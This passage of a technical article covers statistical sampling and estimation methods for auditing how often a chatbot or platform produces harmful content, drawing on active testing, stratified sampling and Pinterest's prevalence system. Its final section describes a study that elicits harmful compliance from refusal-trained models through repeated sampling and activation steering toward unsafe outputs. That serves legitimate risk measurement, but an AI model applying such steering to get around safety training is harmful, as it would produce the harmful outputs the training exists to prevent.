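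The requirement is strict when harm is uncommon. With uniform sampling, a full-strength correction helps only if the mean squared error of the predictions is below the variance of the labels, which is 0.0064 in the example. If a classifier gave a score of 0.9 to just 1% of harmless answers, those answers alone would bring its mean squared error to at least 0.008, and the auditor would do better to leave its predictions out.

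### When uncertainty sampling is optimal

With the correction in place, the variance comes from the classifier's errors, so the best sampling probabilities change. Repeating the minimisation with $(y_i - f_i)^2$ in place of $y_i^2$ gives

$$q_i \propto \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(y_i - f_i)^2\big]}$$

If the classifier is calibrated and $f_i = p_i$, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$. This is highest at a score of 0.5 and falls towards 0 and 1, so it ranks outputs in the same order as uncertainty sampling. A form of uncertainty sampling is therefore the best way to estimate $R$ in this case. This sampling rule is also Neyman allocation applied to single outputs, and in the example it gives the same standard error, 0.114 points.

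How the auditor uses the ranking matters a great deal. A middle-score answer is about 16 times as likely to be drawn as a low-score answer, but there are 110 times as many low-score answers, so they still make up 869 of the thousand reviews. Taking the thousand most uncertain answers would include no low-score answers.

The square root matters too. For yes/no labels, Zrnic and Candès measure uncertainty by $2\min(p, 1-p)$. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) mentions both this score and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and uses the first in its experiments, mixed with uniform sampling. The table shows what each choice would do in the three-stratum example, with calibrated scores and $f_i = p_i$.

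| Sampling probability | Standard error without correction (points) | Standard error with correction (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uniform | 0.253 | 0.181 |
| Proportional to $p$ | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| Proportional to $\min(p, 1-p)$ | 0.237 | 0.235 |
| Half uniform, half $\min(p, 1-p)$ | 0.139 | 0.132 |
| Proportional to $\sqrt{p}$ | 0.120 | 0.115 |
| Proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.125 | 0.114 |

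With the correction, sampling by $\min(p, 1-p)$ is worse than uniform sampling, because it assigns only about 179 reviews to the low stratum. Mixing the two rules equally guards against bad scores, and here it also works much better than either rule alone, because the uniform half covers the low stratum and the other half covers the middle. The two square-root rules are almost equally good, since $1-p$ is close to 1 for nearly every answer.

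Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, reach the same square root while also deciding how many outputs to score. They consider a cheap rater with cost $c_g$ per output and an expensive one with cost $c_h$. If $u(x)$ is the cheap rater's expected squared error on output $x$, the expensive rater should see that output with probability

$$\pi(x) = \min\big(\gamma\sqrt{u(x)},\, 1\big)$$

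Outputs with very large expected errors always go to the expensive rater. When no output's expected error is that large, $\gamma^2$ is the cost ratio $c_g/c_h$ divided by the variance of the expensive ratings minus the average of $u$. Suppose a pharmacist's review costs \$10 and a risk score costs a tenth of a cent. With the strata above, the formula gives one review for every 155 scored answers, so an auditor with a thousand reviews would need to score only 155,000. If the company has already scored the whole million, the scoring money is spent and only the square root still matters.

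This kind of uncertainty sampling is optimal under fairly narrow conditions. The estimand must be a plain average, or the auditor must multiply each score by the output's weight. The estimate must include the correction, the draws must be random with known probabilities, and $u(x)$ must describe the classifier's real errors. A classifier that is confidently wrong about a new drug will have a small $u(x)$ on the answers that need review. Angelopoulos and colleagues also find that uncertainty sampling has no advantage over a constant review rate when the cheap rater is about equally accurate on every output.

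### Letting a model make the estimate

The alternative is to drop the weights altogether. The *active surrogate estimators* for which Kossen and colleagues designed XWED do this by averaging a surrogate model's predictions over the pool. For the rate of harm, the estimate is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi(\text{harmful} \mid x_i)$$

where $\pi$ is the surrogate's probability that an expert would mark output $x_i$ harmful. No sampling probability appears in the formula, so the auditor can use any selection rule, including always taking the output with the highest XWED score or the largest expected fall in $\text{Var}(R)$. A label can also inform the estimate for thousands of similar answers, as the covariance formula assumes.

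A surrogate also revises all its predictions as it learns from new verdicts, whereas in LURE a poor sampling probability early in the audit leaves a poor weight in the final estimate. Surrogates handle noisy verdicts better too. Under the square-root rule, one mistaken verdict of harm on a low-score answer would add 0.12 points to the estimate of $R$, but a good surrogate would treat that verdict as partly noise.

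But the estimate's accuracy depends on the surrogate's accuracy. Kossen and colleagues trace the error to three sources: the pool is finite, the best surrogate of its type may still be wrong, and training may not find that surrogate. The first source disappears if the goal is to estimate the rate in this particular pool. In a test on handwritten digits, the first two sources accounted for 0.00013% and 0.031% of the total error, so almost all of it came from imperfect training.

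In another experiment, Kossen and colleagues kept the surrogate fixed, so the test labels had no effect on the estimate. The estimate was still more accurate than LURE's, because the surrogate had learned from 40,000 training images of the same kind as the test images. When the test data differed from the training data, the fixed surrogate did poorly. A regulator would have good reason to reject an audit that used a fixed surrogate, since the reported rate would be the same whatever the experts found.

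Ashouritaklimi and colleagues add that the bias of a surrogate estimate matters more as the budget grows, because it may remain after the random error has shrunk. They also point out that the estimate has no valid confidence interval without further assumptions about the surrogate. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that low-score answers are harmless, reviewing other answers will not reveal the mistake.

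An auditor can keep much of the benefit by using the surrogate's predictions as $f_i$ in the corrected estimate. Wu and colleagues update the predictor during the audit. Before each draw, they add up the labels collected so far and the current predictions for all the other outputs. They then draw one output, divide its prediction error by its sampling probability, and add the result to that sum. Dividing this total by $N$ gives an unbiased estimate of $R$ from each draw, and they average these estimates to get the final figure.

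This works only if the predictions and probabilities for each draw depend on earlier labels alone, and if every unreviewed output keeps some minimum chance of selection. The auditor therefore can't always review whichever output looks most informative, but a surrogate that is wrong about the low-score answers will make the estimate noisier without biasing it.

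## What have experiments found when the rules are compared?

To compare selection rules, researchers take data that people have fully labelled, hide the labels, and use each rule to choose a limited number to reveal. They then measure how far the resulting estimate is from the true average, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. Nobody has labelled a full month of chatbot answers, so the experiments use other material, such as handwritten digits, film reviews, question-answering systems and people's preferences between two responses.

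### An early test of targeting the estimand

The closest to a direct comparison of the two rules is a 2022 experiment in which Kossen and colleagues tested XWED, their version of BALD that gives disagreement more weight where it affects the measured error. They trained an image classifier on 2,000 handwritten digits with every 7 removed, then estimated its average loss on 60,000 digits that included the usual share of 7s. Because the training data had no 7s, they contributed heavily to the classifier's loss. A chatbot answering questions about a drug released after its training would be in a similar position.

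The researchers compared three rules for choosing the labels used to train a surrogate model, which then made the estimate. All three beat random sampling, and XWED gave the lowest error across 100 runs. XWED selected mostly 7s at first, then a wider mix once the surrogate could predict the loss on 7s. BALD did not prioritize 7s, and its error fell much more slowly early on, although it caught up later. Sampling in proportion to expected loss selected almost only 7s, which worked well at first, but the surrogate then stopped improving on the other digits.

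The result supports sampling for the quantity of interest, mainly when labels are few. However, the team that designed XWED ran this comparison on only one dataset and left out plain uncertainty sampling. The result also depends on using a surrogate model to make the estimate. When importance weighting was used instead, both XWED and BALD did worse than random sampling.

None of the later studies below chose labels by EPIG or by the covariance formula for the expected fall in $\text{Var}(R)$. The BayesAME experiments used that formula, but on benchmark questions that earlier models had already answered. Most of the newer work addresses the narrower question of how much more heavily to sample where a model is uncertain.

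### Proportional sampling within strata

A new method often changes both which items get labeled and how the estimate uses the labels, so it is hard to tell which change helped. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues compared estimators on the same labels, then kept the estimator fixed and compared ways of choosing which items to label.

The researchers used three collections of human preferences between chatbot responses: AlpacaFarm, with 648 pairs, Chatbot Arena, with 2,870, and HelpSteer3, with 2,017. Two language models, Mistral and Qwen, scored every pair. The researchers also used 19 question-answering systems that had each answered the same 1,000 questions. People had recorded whether the cited evidence supported each answer, and a program called AutoAIS supplied the scores. There were 27 settings in total. In the main tests, the budget was a quarter of the pool.

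The simplest way to use the scores is to sort the outputs by score, divide the list into ten equal strata, and label the same proportion of each. On the preference data, random sampling without these strata had a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than sampling with them. For one question-answering system, it was almost three times as high. Shuffling the scores among the outputs eliminated the advantage of stratifying, so it must have come from information in the scores.

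Once the sample was stratified, correcting the estimate with the same scores added little. Four kinds of correction reduced the error on the preference data by 4% to 38% without strata, but with ten strata their effect ranged from a 1% reduction to a 9% increase. Strata also have the advantage of depending only on the order of the scores, so a judge that is far too confident but ranks the outputs correctly produces the same strata as a calibrated one.

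### Letting the judge set the quotas

Liu and colleagues next kept the strata and the estimator fixed and changed the number of labels in each stratum. For yes/no labels, their quotas were

$$n_h \propto W_h\sqrt{\bar{s}_h(1-\bar{s}_h)}$$

where $\bar{s}_h$ is the average score in stratum $h$. This is Neyman allocation with the judge's score in place of the unknown rate. It is therefore a test of estimand-targeted sampling in its simplest form, with the judge supplying the uncertainty. But the ten strata were equal in size, so the quotas for each question-answering system depended on uncertainty alone. The experiment cannot show how the two rules differ when the uncertain outputs are a tiny part of the pool.

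Because the researchers had every label, they could also calculate the best possible quotas. The table shows changes in mean squared error relative to proportional sampling in the same strata.

| Data | Best possible quotas | Quotas from the judge's scores |
|---|---:|---:|
| AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena (6 settings) | −1.0% to −3.3% | −0.4% to +3.9% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral as judge | −7.5% | −3.0% |
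| HelpSteer3, Qwen as judge | −11.1% | −7.1% |
| 19 question-answering systems | −7.8% to −69.3% | −49.5% to +71.7% |

The judge's quotas reduced the error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems. The largest reduction, 49.5%, was for a system whose human verdicts were identical within each of the five lowest strata. Labels in those strata were mostly wasted, and the quotas moved them to strata where verdicts differed.

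The 71.7% rise is the case described earlier, in which the scores were confident even though human verdicts varied, and the top stratum went from 25 labels to 5. A stratum's contribution to the variance of the estimate is proportional to $1/n_h - 1/N_h$. With 100 answers in the stratum, the cut made that contribution more than six times as large. The 20 freed labels went to other strata but did not reduce the variance there enough to compensate.

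The system with the second-largest rise in error, 51%, and the one with the largest both used AutoAIS to choose among candidate pieces of evidence. AutoAIS also supplied the scores for the quotas. No other system's error rose by more than 9%. Using AutoAIS for both purposes probably contributed to the larger rises, because if a system keeps whichever evidence scores highest, its answers will score well even when the evidence is poor. An auditor could have the same problem if a company already blocks outputs with the classifier that provides the risk scores, because the harmful outputs that get through will be those the classifier scored as safe.

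To test the effect of overconfidence directly, Liu and colleagues altered the judge's probabilities and left the strata alone. With a setting $T$ called the temperature, each probability $p_k$ becomes

$$\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 0.5$ a probability of 0.8 sharpens to 0.94, and at $T = 2$ it softens to 0.67. Sharpening raised the error in 26 of the 27 settings, and softening lowered it in 20. Better calibration may not fully explain the improvement, because softening also moved the quotas closer to proportional ones in 25 settings, and in one setting the error fell even though the scores became less well calibrated. The direction is clear, although 26 out of 27 is weaker evidence than it sounds because the settings share data.

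In another experiment, the researchers assigned about a fifth of the labels proportionally and the rest by the judge's quotas. The error was lower than with fully proportional sampling for 17 of the 19 systems, compared with 13 when the quotas determined all the labels. The largest increase in error fell from 72% to 25%, and the largest reduction was still about half. The proportional share protects against bad quotas much as a uniform share protects importance weighting against bad scores.

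### Learning the quotas from the labels

The labels from that proportional fifth can also serve as a pilot for setting the remaining quotas. Liu and colleagues used the pilot to estimate the spread in each stratum, but the resulting quotas gave a higher error than the judge's quotas for all 19 question-answering systems. Averaging the two sets of quotas gave a lower error than the judge's quotas for 17 of those systems, typically by about 7%, but in only one of the eight preference settings.

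Learned quotas also made the stated uncertainty unreliable. If a small pilot happens to find no variation in a stratum, that stratum gets few further labels, so the unrepresentative pilot labels have more weight in its average. With fully learned quotas, 95% intervals contained the true average only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. With averaged quotas, they contained it 88% to 94% of the time. Auditors who want to publish an interval therefore have good reason to fix the quotas before the first review.

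The judge's quotas gave a lower error for most systems, but they identified the best of the 19 systems less often than proportional sampling did. With 250 labels per system, proportional sampling identified it in 99.1% of runs and the judge's quotas in 97.2%. With 100 labels per system, the figures were 89.9% and 85.8%. The best system was one of the two that used AutoAIS to select evidence, so the judge's quotas gave a particularly noisy estimate for it. The same could happen in an audit of several versions of a chatbot.

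### A stronger baseline for active methods

Proportional sampling within score strata is also a harder baseline to beat than uniform sampling for methods that give each output its own sampling probability. Liu and colleagues tested two such methods on the question-answering systems, with about 250 labels for each. They used the active inference method of Zrnic and Candès and the robust version by Li and colleagues. The robust version beat uniform sampling with the same pilot and estimator for 18 of the 19 systems. It beat proportional sampling within score strata for only four systems, while the original method did so for seven.

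Uneven sampling helped, but usually less than sorting by score. The robust method also controls only the expected number of labels, and it went over budget in about 48% of runs. That is a problem if the pharmacists have time for only a thousand reviews. Adjusting for the number of labels each method actually used did not change the counts of four and seven.

This affects how much weight to give other studies, because most of them use simple random sampling as the baseline. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) estimated the average loss of Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters when classifying film reviews, financial news, hate speech, and subjective or objective sentences. The surrogate was a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt and no further training. The researchers sampled by expected loss and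 used the LURE weights.

Across datasets, models and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in squared error was 32% compared with random sampling. Because the error is squared, random sampling would need roughly 47% more labels to match that. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well even for evaluating the model ten times its size.

Berrada and colleagues also tried sampling in proportion to the surrogate's entropy, which avoids running the larger model on the whole pool. They call this surprisingly effective. It is probably the most encouraging result here for uncertainty sampling, but they still selected examples at random and weighted the estimate, rather than simply averaging the losses of the most uncertain examples.

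The 32% may not carry over to a rate of harm. These experiments used a logarithmic loss, which can be very large on a few examples, so a method that finds those examples can gain a lot. With yes/no labels, as shown earlier, sampling in proportion to the expected label is no better than random sampling, even when the scores are perfectly calibrated.

Wrong labels caused one failure. On the film reviews, the 70-billion-parameter surrogate performed badly when the model under test also had 70 billion parameters. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 136 reviews in the pool of 10,000 on which the tested model had the highest loss, and found that 67% were labelled wrongly. Removing those 136 reviews fixed the problem completely, so about 90 wrong labels, less than 1% of the pool, were enough to spoil the estimate. A strong surrogate predicts a small loss on an easy review and gives it a low sampling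 probability. If that review is selected anyway and its label is wrong, a large loss receives a large weight. The smaller surrogate performed well on the same uncleaned data.

A pharmacist's mistake on a low-score answer would do similar damage. So it may be worth asking a second pharmacist to check any verdict of "harmful" with a very large weight, provided the auditor also checks some verdicts of "harmless". If only "harmful" verdicts can be overturned, the corrections will bias the rate downwards.

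### Is the gain from the choice or the correction?

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested their corrected version of LURE on four regression datasets and two image datasets, with 500 labels and 1,000 trials. It had a lower median squared error than random sampling, uncorrected LURE and surrogate estimates in nearly every comparison, though surrogate estimates sometimes did better with very few labels. On both image datasets, random sampling beat uncorrected LURE, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly and the weights turned its errors into variance.

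Further experiments on four of the datasets removed one part of the method at a time. The estimates got worse when the method's choice of examples was kept without the correction, and when a prediction-based correction was used with randomly chosen examples. The improvement therefore required both the correction and sampling probabilities designed for the errors that remain after it.

This is better evidence for uneven sampling than a comparison with uncorrected random sampling, but none of the baselines used strata. Liu and colleagues tried LURE inside their strata, with a fixed surrogate and without tuning the strength of the correction. With proportional quotas, the error ranged from 5% lower to 16% higher than with random sampling in the same strata. Their version was simpler, so the result doesn't rule out a gain from the full method, but it suggests that sorting into strata already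 provides much of the benefit of uneven sampling.

The choice of error measure also matters. Both Berrada and colleagues and Ashouritaklimi and colleagues report mainly the median squared error over many runs. The median hardly changes when a few runs go badly wrong, which is how weighted estimates tend to fail. In 2022, Kossen and colleagues saw LURE's average error occasionally jump because one heavily weighted example had an unexpected loss. An auditor will run the procedure once, and so should care about the bad runs too.

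Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's responses to Claude 2.1's, using 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For a typical error of 5 percentage points, their active rule needed about 40% of the budget required when using expensive ratings alone. But each expensive rating was a majority vote of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash ratings rather than a person's judgment, and the cheap ratings came from a smaller model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. The researchers had also estimated the rule's settings in advance from comparisons between other models.

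Most of that saving came from combining cheap and expensive ratings. A rule that sent every comparison to the expensive rater with the same probability did nearly as well as the active rule, both here and on question-answering data with human labels. The active rule had a clearer advantage when the researchers kept only the quarter of comparisons with the lowest estimated uncertainty and the quarter with the highest. In that artificial pool, it needed about half the budget required when using only expensive ratings.

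When the researchers had no related data, they labelled the first 200 examples in full to estimate the settings. The active rule still improved on expensive ratings alone, but by less.

### Low-confidence sampling in social science

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) include uncertainty sampling in its most literal form in *Large Language Model Hacking*, a large study of text annotation. They repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 language models to test whether the models' labels would lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion about a difference between two groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses.

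As a remedy, they added human labels and chose the texts in three ways:

- *Random sampling* gave every text the same chance.
- *Low-confidence sampling* took the texts for which the language model stated the lowest confidence.
- *Active sampling* trained a second model to predict annotation errors and sampled in proportion to the predicted error, with a 10% uniform share.

The researchers combined each sampling rule with different ways of using the labels, and their main findings concern how the labels are used. Using only 100 human labels produced false positives, meaning differences that were not there, about 10% of the time. Mixing human and model labels without a correction raised this to between 30% and 40%. Statistical corrections reduced false positives to the intended level but increased the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points.

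This is a reason not to treat model labels as free extra data, but it is less informative about how to estimate a rate. Low-confidence sampling could distort the rates in both groups in the same way, leaving the difference between them roughly intact but making each rate wrong. Baumann and colleagues also removed every text on which the annotators disagreed. In an audit, uncertainty sampling would select many such texts for review.

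### What predicts a gain

Differences in how much the labels vary are the first thing to look for. Proportional sampling in strata has a variance of $\sum_h W_h\sigma_h^2/n$, and the best quotas reduce it to $\left(\sum_h W_h\sigma_h\right)^2/n$, if the sample is a small part of the pool. The share of the variance that better quotas can remove is therefore

$$\frac{\sum_h W_h(\sigma_h - \bar{\sigma})^2}{\sum_h W_h\sigma_h^2}, \qquad \bar{\sigma} = \sum_h W_h\sigma_h$$

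If half of a pool has a rate of 50% and the other half a rate of 20%, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.4, and perfect quotas would remove only 1.2% of the variance. This explains why there was so little to gain on AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, where verdicts vary almost everywhere. In the three-stratum chatbot example, the same formula gives a 60% reduction. An auditor can put rough guesses into the formula before deciding whether anything more complicated than proportional sampling is worthwhile.

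The scores also have to show where the labels vary. A judge can be accurate overall and still fail at this, as happened with the systems that selected evidence with AutoAIS. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that a version of their rule with access to the cheap rater's true errors often did much better than the real one, so the problem was the estimate of uncertainty. Old labels from a similar pool can help check the scores. Liu and colleagues found no reliable way to tell from the scores alone which procedure would do best on a new pool, and when there are no old labels, they recommend starting with proportional sampling in five to ten strata.

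Finally, there must be enough labels to learn from. On HelpSteer3 with Qwen as judge, the gain from the judge's quotas fell from 7.1% to 2.6% when the budget dropped from a quarter of the pool to a twentieth. At the smaller budget, fitting a separate correction in each stratum raised the error on the preference data by 30% to 106%. Using too many strata can also raise the error. HelpSteer3 has four groups of tasks, and with 100 labels, ten strata per group left 30 of the 40 strata with only two labels each. Five strata per group gave a lower error.

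## What changes when the harm is rare and most outputs score as safe?

OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Nine in ten random samples of a thousand messages would include none. When cases are this rare, an auditor relies on risk scores to find harmful outputs and on reviewers to make very few mistakes.

### A live system at Pinterest

Social media companies have worked on this problem for years. Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates every day what share of views went to posts that break its rules, which is the view-weighted rate $R_{\text{exp}}$. The system has run for over a year, and Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give its details. Each post has a sampling weight

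$$w_i = v_i^{\nu}\,(s_i^{\gamma} + \varepsilon)$$

where $v_i$ is the number of views that day, $s_i$ is the risk score (not a severity weight here) and $\varepsilon$ is a small floor. The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly views and scores affect selection. Pinterest sets both to 1. A post without a score can receive the day's median score, so new content stays eligible.

To draw $m$ posts, the system picks a random number $U_i$ between 0 and 1 for each post, computes $-\log(U_i)/w_i$, and keeps the $m$ posts with the smallest results. This takes one pass through the log. A post's result averages $1/w_i$, so a post with twice the weight of another is twice as likely as the other to have the smaller result. The probability that post $i$ has the smallest result of all is $q_i = w_i/\sum_j w_j$.

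An AI model labels the sampled posts, using instructions that policy experts have reviewed. The estimate then divides by the sampling probabilities:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{exp}} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{m} v_{i_k} y_{i_k}/q_{i_k}}{\sum_{k=1}^{m} v_{i_k}/q_{i_k}}$$

With Pinterest's settings, $v_i/q_i$ is proportional to $1/(s_i+\varepsilon)$. The views cancel, and each label counts in inverse proportion to the post's score.

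Such uneven weights cost precision. Pinterest tracks the cost with the *effective sample size*,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_k a_k\right)^2}{\sum_k a_k^2}, \qquad a_k = \frac{v_{i_k}}{q_{i_k}}$$

which equals $m$ when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single label outweighs the rest.

Dobi and colleagues tested different values of $\gamma$ on an artificial population of 300,000 posts, of which about 0.5% broke the rules. They drew 10,000 posts at a time and repeated each test 500 times. The table gives their results, with the share of violating posts for $\gamma = 2$ calculated from the distributions they used.

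| $\gamma$ | Violating posts in sample | ESS as share of $m$ | Width of 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.01 | 2.9 |

At $\gamma = 4$ the sample contains ten times as many violating posts as at $\gamma = 1$, but a few very large weights dominate every estimate.

These results differ from the square-root rule, which would set $\gamma$ to 0.5, because the simulated scores are not probabilities. In the simulation, a post with a score of 0.5 has only a 0.5% chance of breaking the rules, and the odds of a violation grow in proportion to $[s/(1-s)]^{4.5}$. For low scores, the square root of the probability therefore grows roughly as $s^{2.25}$, which is close to $\gamma = 2$. If the scores were calibrated, $\gamma = 1$ would mean sampling in proportion to the probability of harm, which has no advantage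 over random sampling for yes/no labels. An auditor who uses Pinterest's formula should check how the scores relate to the probability of harm before using the same exponent.

The evidence from the live system is harder to interpret, because a higher share of violating posts in the sample does not necessarily make the estimate more precise. Using the scores raised that share by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. In the three-stratum chatbot example, sampling in proportion to calibrated scores would raise the share of harmful answers among those reviewed from 0.64% to 49% without reducing the standard error.

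Effective sample size can also mislead, because it does not depend on the labels. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores much less accurate, the interval became 63% wider, yet the effective sample size rose slightly, from 43% to 49% of $m$. The interval widened because the sample contained fewer violating posts. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate, as it should when the weights come from known probabilities.

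### Harmful answers with very low scores

The most damaging scoring errors are low scores for harmful outputs. In the earlier example, the classifier scores the low stratum at 0.01% when the true rate there is 0.1%. An auditor who samples in proportion to the scores sends only 18 of the 1,000 reviews to that stratum. In 98% of audits, the pharmacists find no harmful answers there, and the estimated overall rate is about 0.55%. In most of the others, they find one, which adds 5.5 percentage points and brings the estimate to about 6%, over nine times the true overall rate.

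A floor reduces these jumps by making low-score answers more likely to be drawn. The next table shows its effect in this example, assuming every answer has the same number of views.

| Floor added to each score | Reviews in low stratum | Effect of one harmful low-score answer (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.000001 | 18 | 5.5 | 0.738 |
| 0.001 | 166 | 0.60 | 0.243 |
| 0.01 | 643 | 0.15 | 0.128 |
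| 0.1 | 939 | 0.11 | 0.137 |

To limit the weights, the floor has to be large compared with the average score, $\bar{s}$. Adding $\varepsilon$ to every score is the same as drawing a share $\varepsilon/(\bar{s}+\varepsilon)$ of the sample without regard to the scores. Here $\bar{s}$ is 0.0055, so a floor of 0.01 makes that share 64%. In Pinterest's simulation the floor is 0.000001 and the average score is about 0.2, so the share is only about one draw in 200,000. A floor that small prevents bias by keeping every post eligible, but it hardly limits the weights.

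Pinterest deals with large weights mainly after sampling. It resamples each day's labels to see how much the estimate varies, and flags days when a few heavily weighted violations dominate. If the rate moves enough to trigger an alert, the system labels the same posts again and experts check the most influential violations. Pinterest also sends a random subset of each daily sample to human reviewers, who can catch missed violations as well as posts wrongly labeled as violations.

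### When mistaken verdicts outnumber real harms

Let $r$ be the share of harmful outputs that reviewers correctly mark harmful, and $f$ the share of harmless outputs that they wrongly mark harmful. On average they will record a rate of

$$R_{\text{rec}} = rR + f(1-R)$$

Suppose 1,000 of the million chatbot answers are harmful, so $R = 0.1\%$, and take $r = 90\%$ and $f = 0.1\%$. If reviewers read every answer, they would correctly mark 900 as harmful and wrongly mark 999 harmless ones as harmful. More than half of the recorded harms would be false, and the recorded rate would be 0.19%, almost twice the true one. Missed harms alone would lower the rate by only a tenth. As $R$ falls, the relative error from missed harms stays the same, but that from false alarms grows as $f/R$.

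A false-positive rate of 0.1% is hard for both people and machines to achieve. Pinterest tested reviewers on items that experts had already labeled. A majority vote of three trained reviewers had a false-positive rate 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's in one policy area, and 1.3 points lower in another. So single reviewers must have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% and 1.3% of the harmless items in those areas. Such test sets probably contain more borderline cases than ordinary traffic does, but if only 0.1% of outputs are harmful, even a tenth of that error would produce more false positives than there are harmful outputs.

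If the auditor knows $r$ and $f$, they can solve the equation for $R$:

$$R = \frac{R_{\text{rec}} - f}{r - f} = \frac{0.0019 - 0.001}{0.9 - 0.001} \approx 0.001$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for AI models that grade other models' outputs.

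$f$ is hard to measure. Suppose a panel identifies 2,000 answers that are certainly harmless, and the auditor counts how many of them the reviewers mark harmful. On average, the reviewers will mark two. About 14% of the time they will mark none, which makes the corrected rate 0.21%, and about as often they will mark four or more, which makes it negative. To measure $f$ with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, the auditor would need about 100,000 harmless answers, a hundred times the review budget.

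Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to an AI judge that checked whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the paper used only three human labels to estimate how well the judge recognised items outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The formula also fails when the reviewer or judge misses too much. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when $r$ is barely above $f$, because the denominator is close to zero. With $r = 30\%$ and $f = 20\%$, a one-point error in the recorded rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a worse case, in which an AI judge of automated transaction agents flagged nothing. No correction can recover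 the true rate from a recorded rate of zero, so the only remedy was independent human labels.

Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate and keeps $f$ as low as it can. It applies the correction when the estimate of $f$ reaches about a tenth of the recorded rate, or when the AI labels differ from human ones by enough to look like a real change. It estimates $r$ and $f$ on posts from the same weighted sample, because reviewers may find widely viewed or high-risk posts harder to judge than the items in a convenient test set. An auditor with only a thousand expert reviews can rarely estimate $f$ well enough to correct a rate of 0.1%. Having experts give a second opinion on a random part of the sample is probably a better use of their time than correcting the rate from a handful of checks.

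### From posts to AI outputs

Much of the Pinterest system would work on a chatbot's log. An auditor can record every sampling probability, use risk scores only to choose outputs, and analyse one sample by country, product or topic. The labelling budget is harder to transfer. In the configurations that Dobi and colleagues report, Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day to detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in the rate. It can label this many because an AI model does most of the labelling.

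View counts are much less useful for choosing which AI outputs to review than for choosing social media posts. Facebook compares its measurements to testing an air sample for pollutants. It samples posts by views, so a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post seen once, and one review can account for a large share of what people saw. Most chatbot answers have a single reader, so the view count $v_i$ is 1 for nearly all of them and the auditor has only the risk scores.

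Meta also samples more heavily where violations are more common, such as in groups. For very rare violations, it publishes only an upper limit on the rate. Two people may review the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. These practices suit a chatbot audit well, but Meta's measurements exclude private conversations, which make up almost all of a chatbot's log. Reviewers may also need to read a long exchange to judge one chatbot answer, whereas a public post more often makes sense alone.

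*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* describes a related Pinterest system that avoids labelling a new sample for every experiment. The system estimates the rate in each group of scores once, then applies those rates to the mix of scores in any experiment. In about 300 checks, its 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time. When Pinterest filtered out posts with high scores in one category, however, the score-based estimate of the fall in the rate was 27%, compared with 19% from direct labelling. Some of that gap may be chance. A new version of a chatbot poses a greater risk, because it may make different kinds of mistake, and a score of 0.01 may no longer correspond to the same rate as it did for the old version.

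AI outputs have one advantage over posts. An auditor with access to the model can ask it the same question again.

### Estimating rare behaviour from new answers

A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so each question $c$ has some probability $Q(c)$ of getting a harmful answer. The log normally contains one answer to each question. If $Q(c)$ is one in 10,000, that answer is almost certainly harmless, and the auditor learns almost nothing about $Q(c)$ from reading it.

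*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. The study put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer, but when it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

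Generating 10,000 answers per question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling with a less safe version of the model. They compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the average difference to its activity while it writes. This makes harmful answers more common. To keep the two versions similar, they can blend in the original model's predictions or hand over to the original after the first few words. The estimate from $k$ answers is

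$$\hat{Q}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_j \mid c)}{u(x_j \mid c)}\,h(x_j)$$

where $p$ and $u$ are the probabilities of answer $x_j$ under the original and unsafe versions, and $h$ is 1 if an AI judge calls it harmful. If the unsafe version writes some harmful answer with probability 0.05 and the original with probability 0.000005, the answer counts as 0.0001 of a harmful one.

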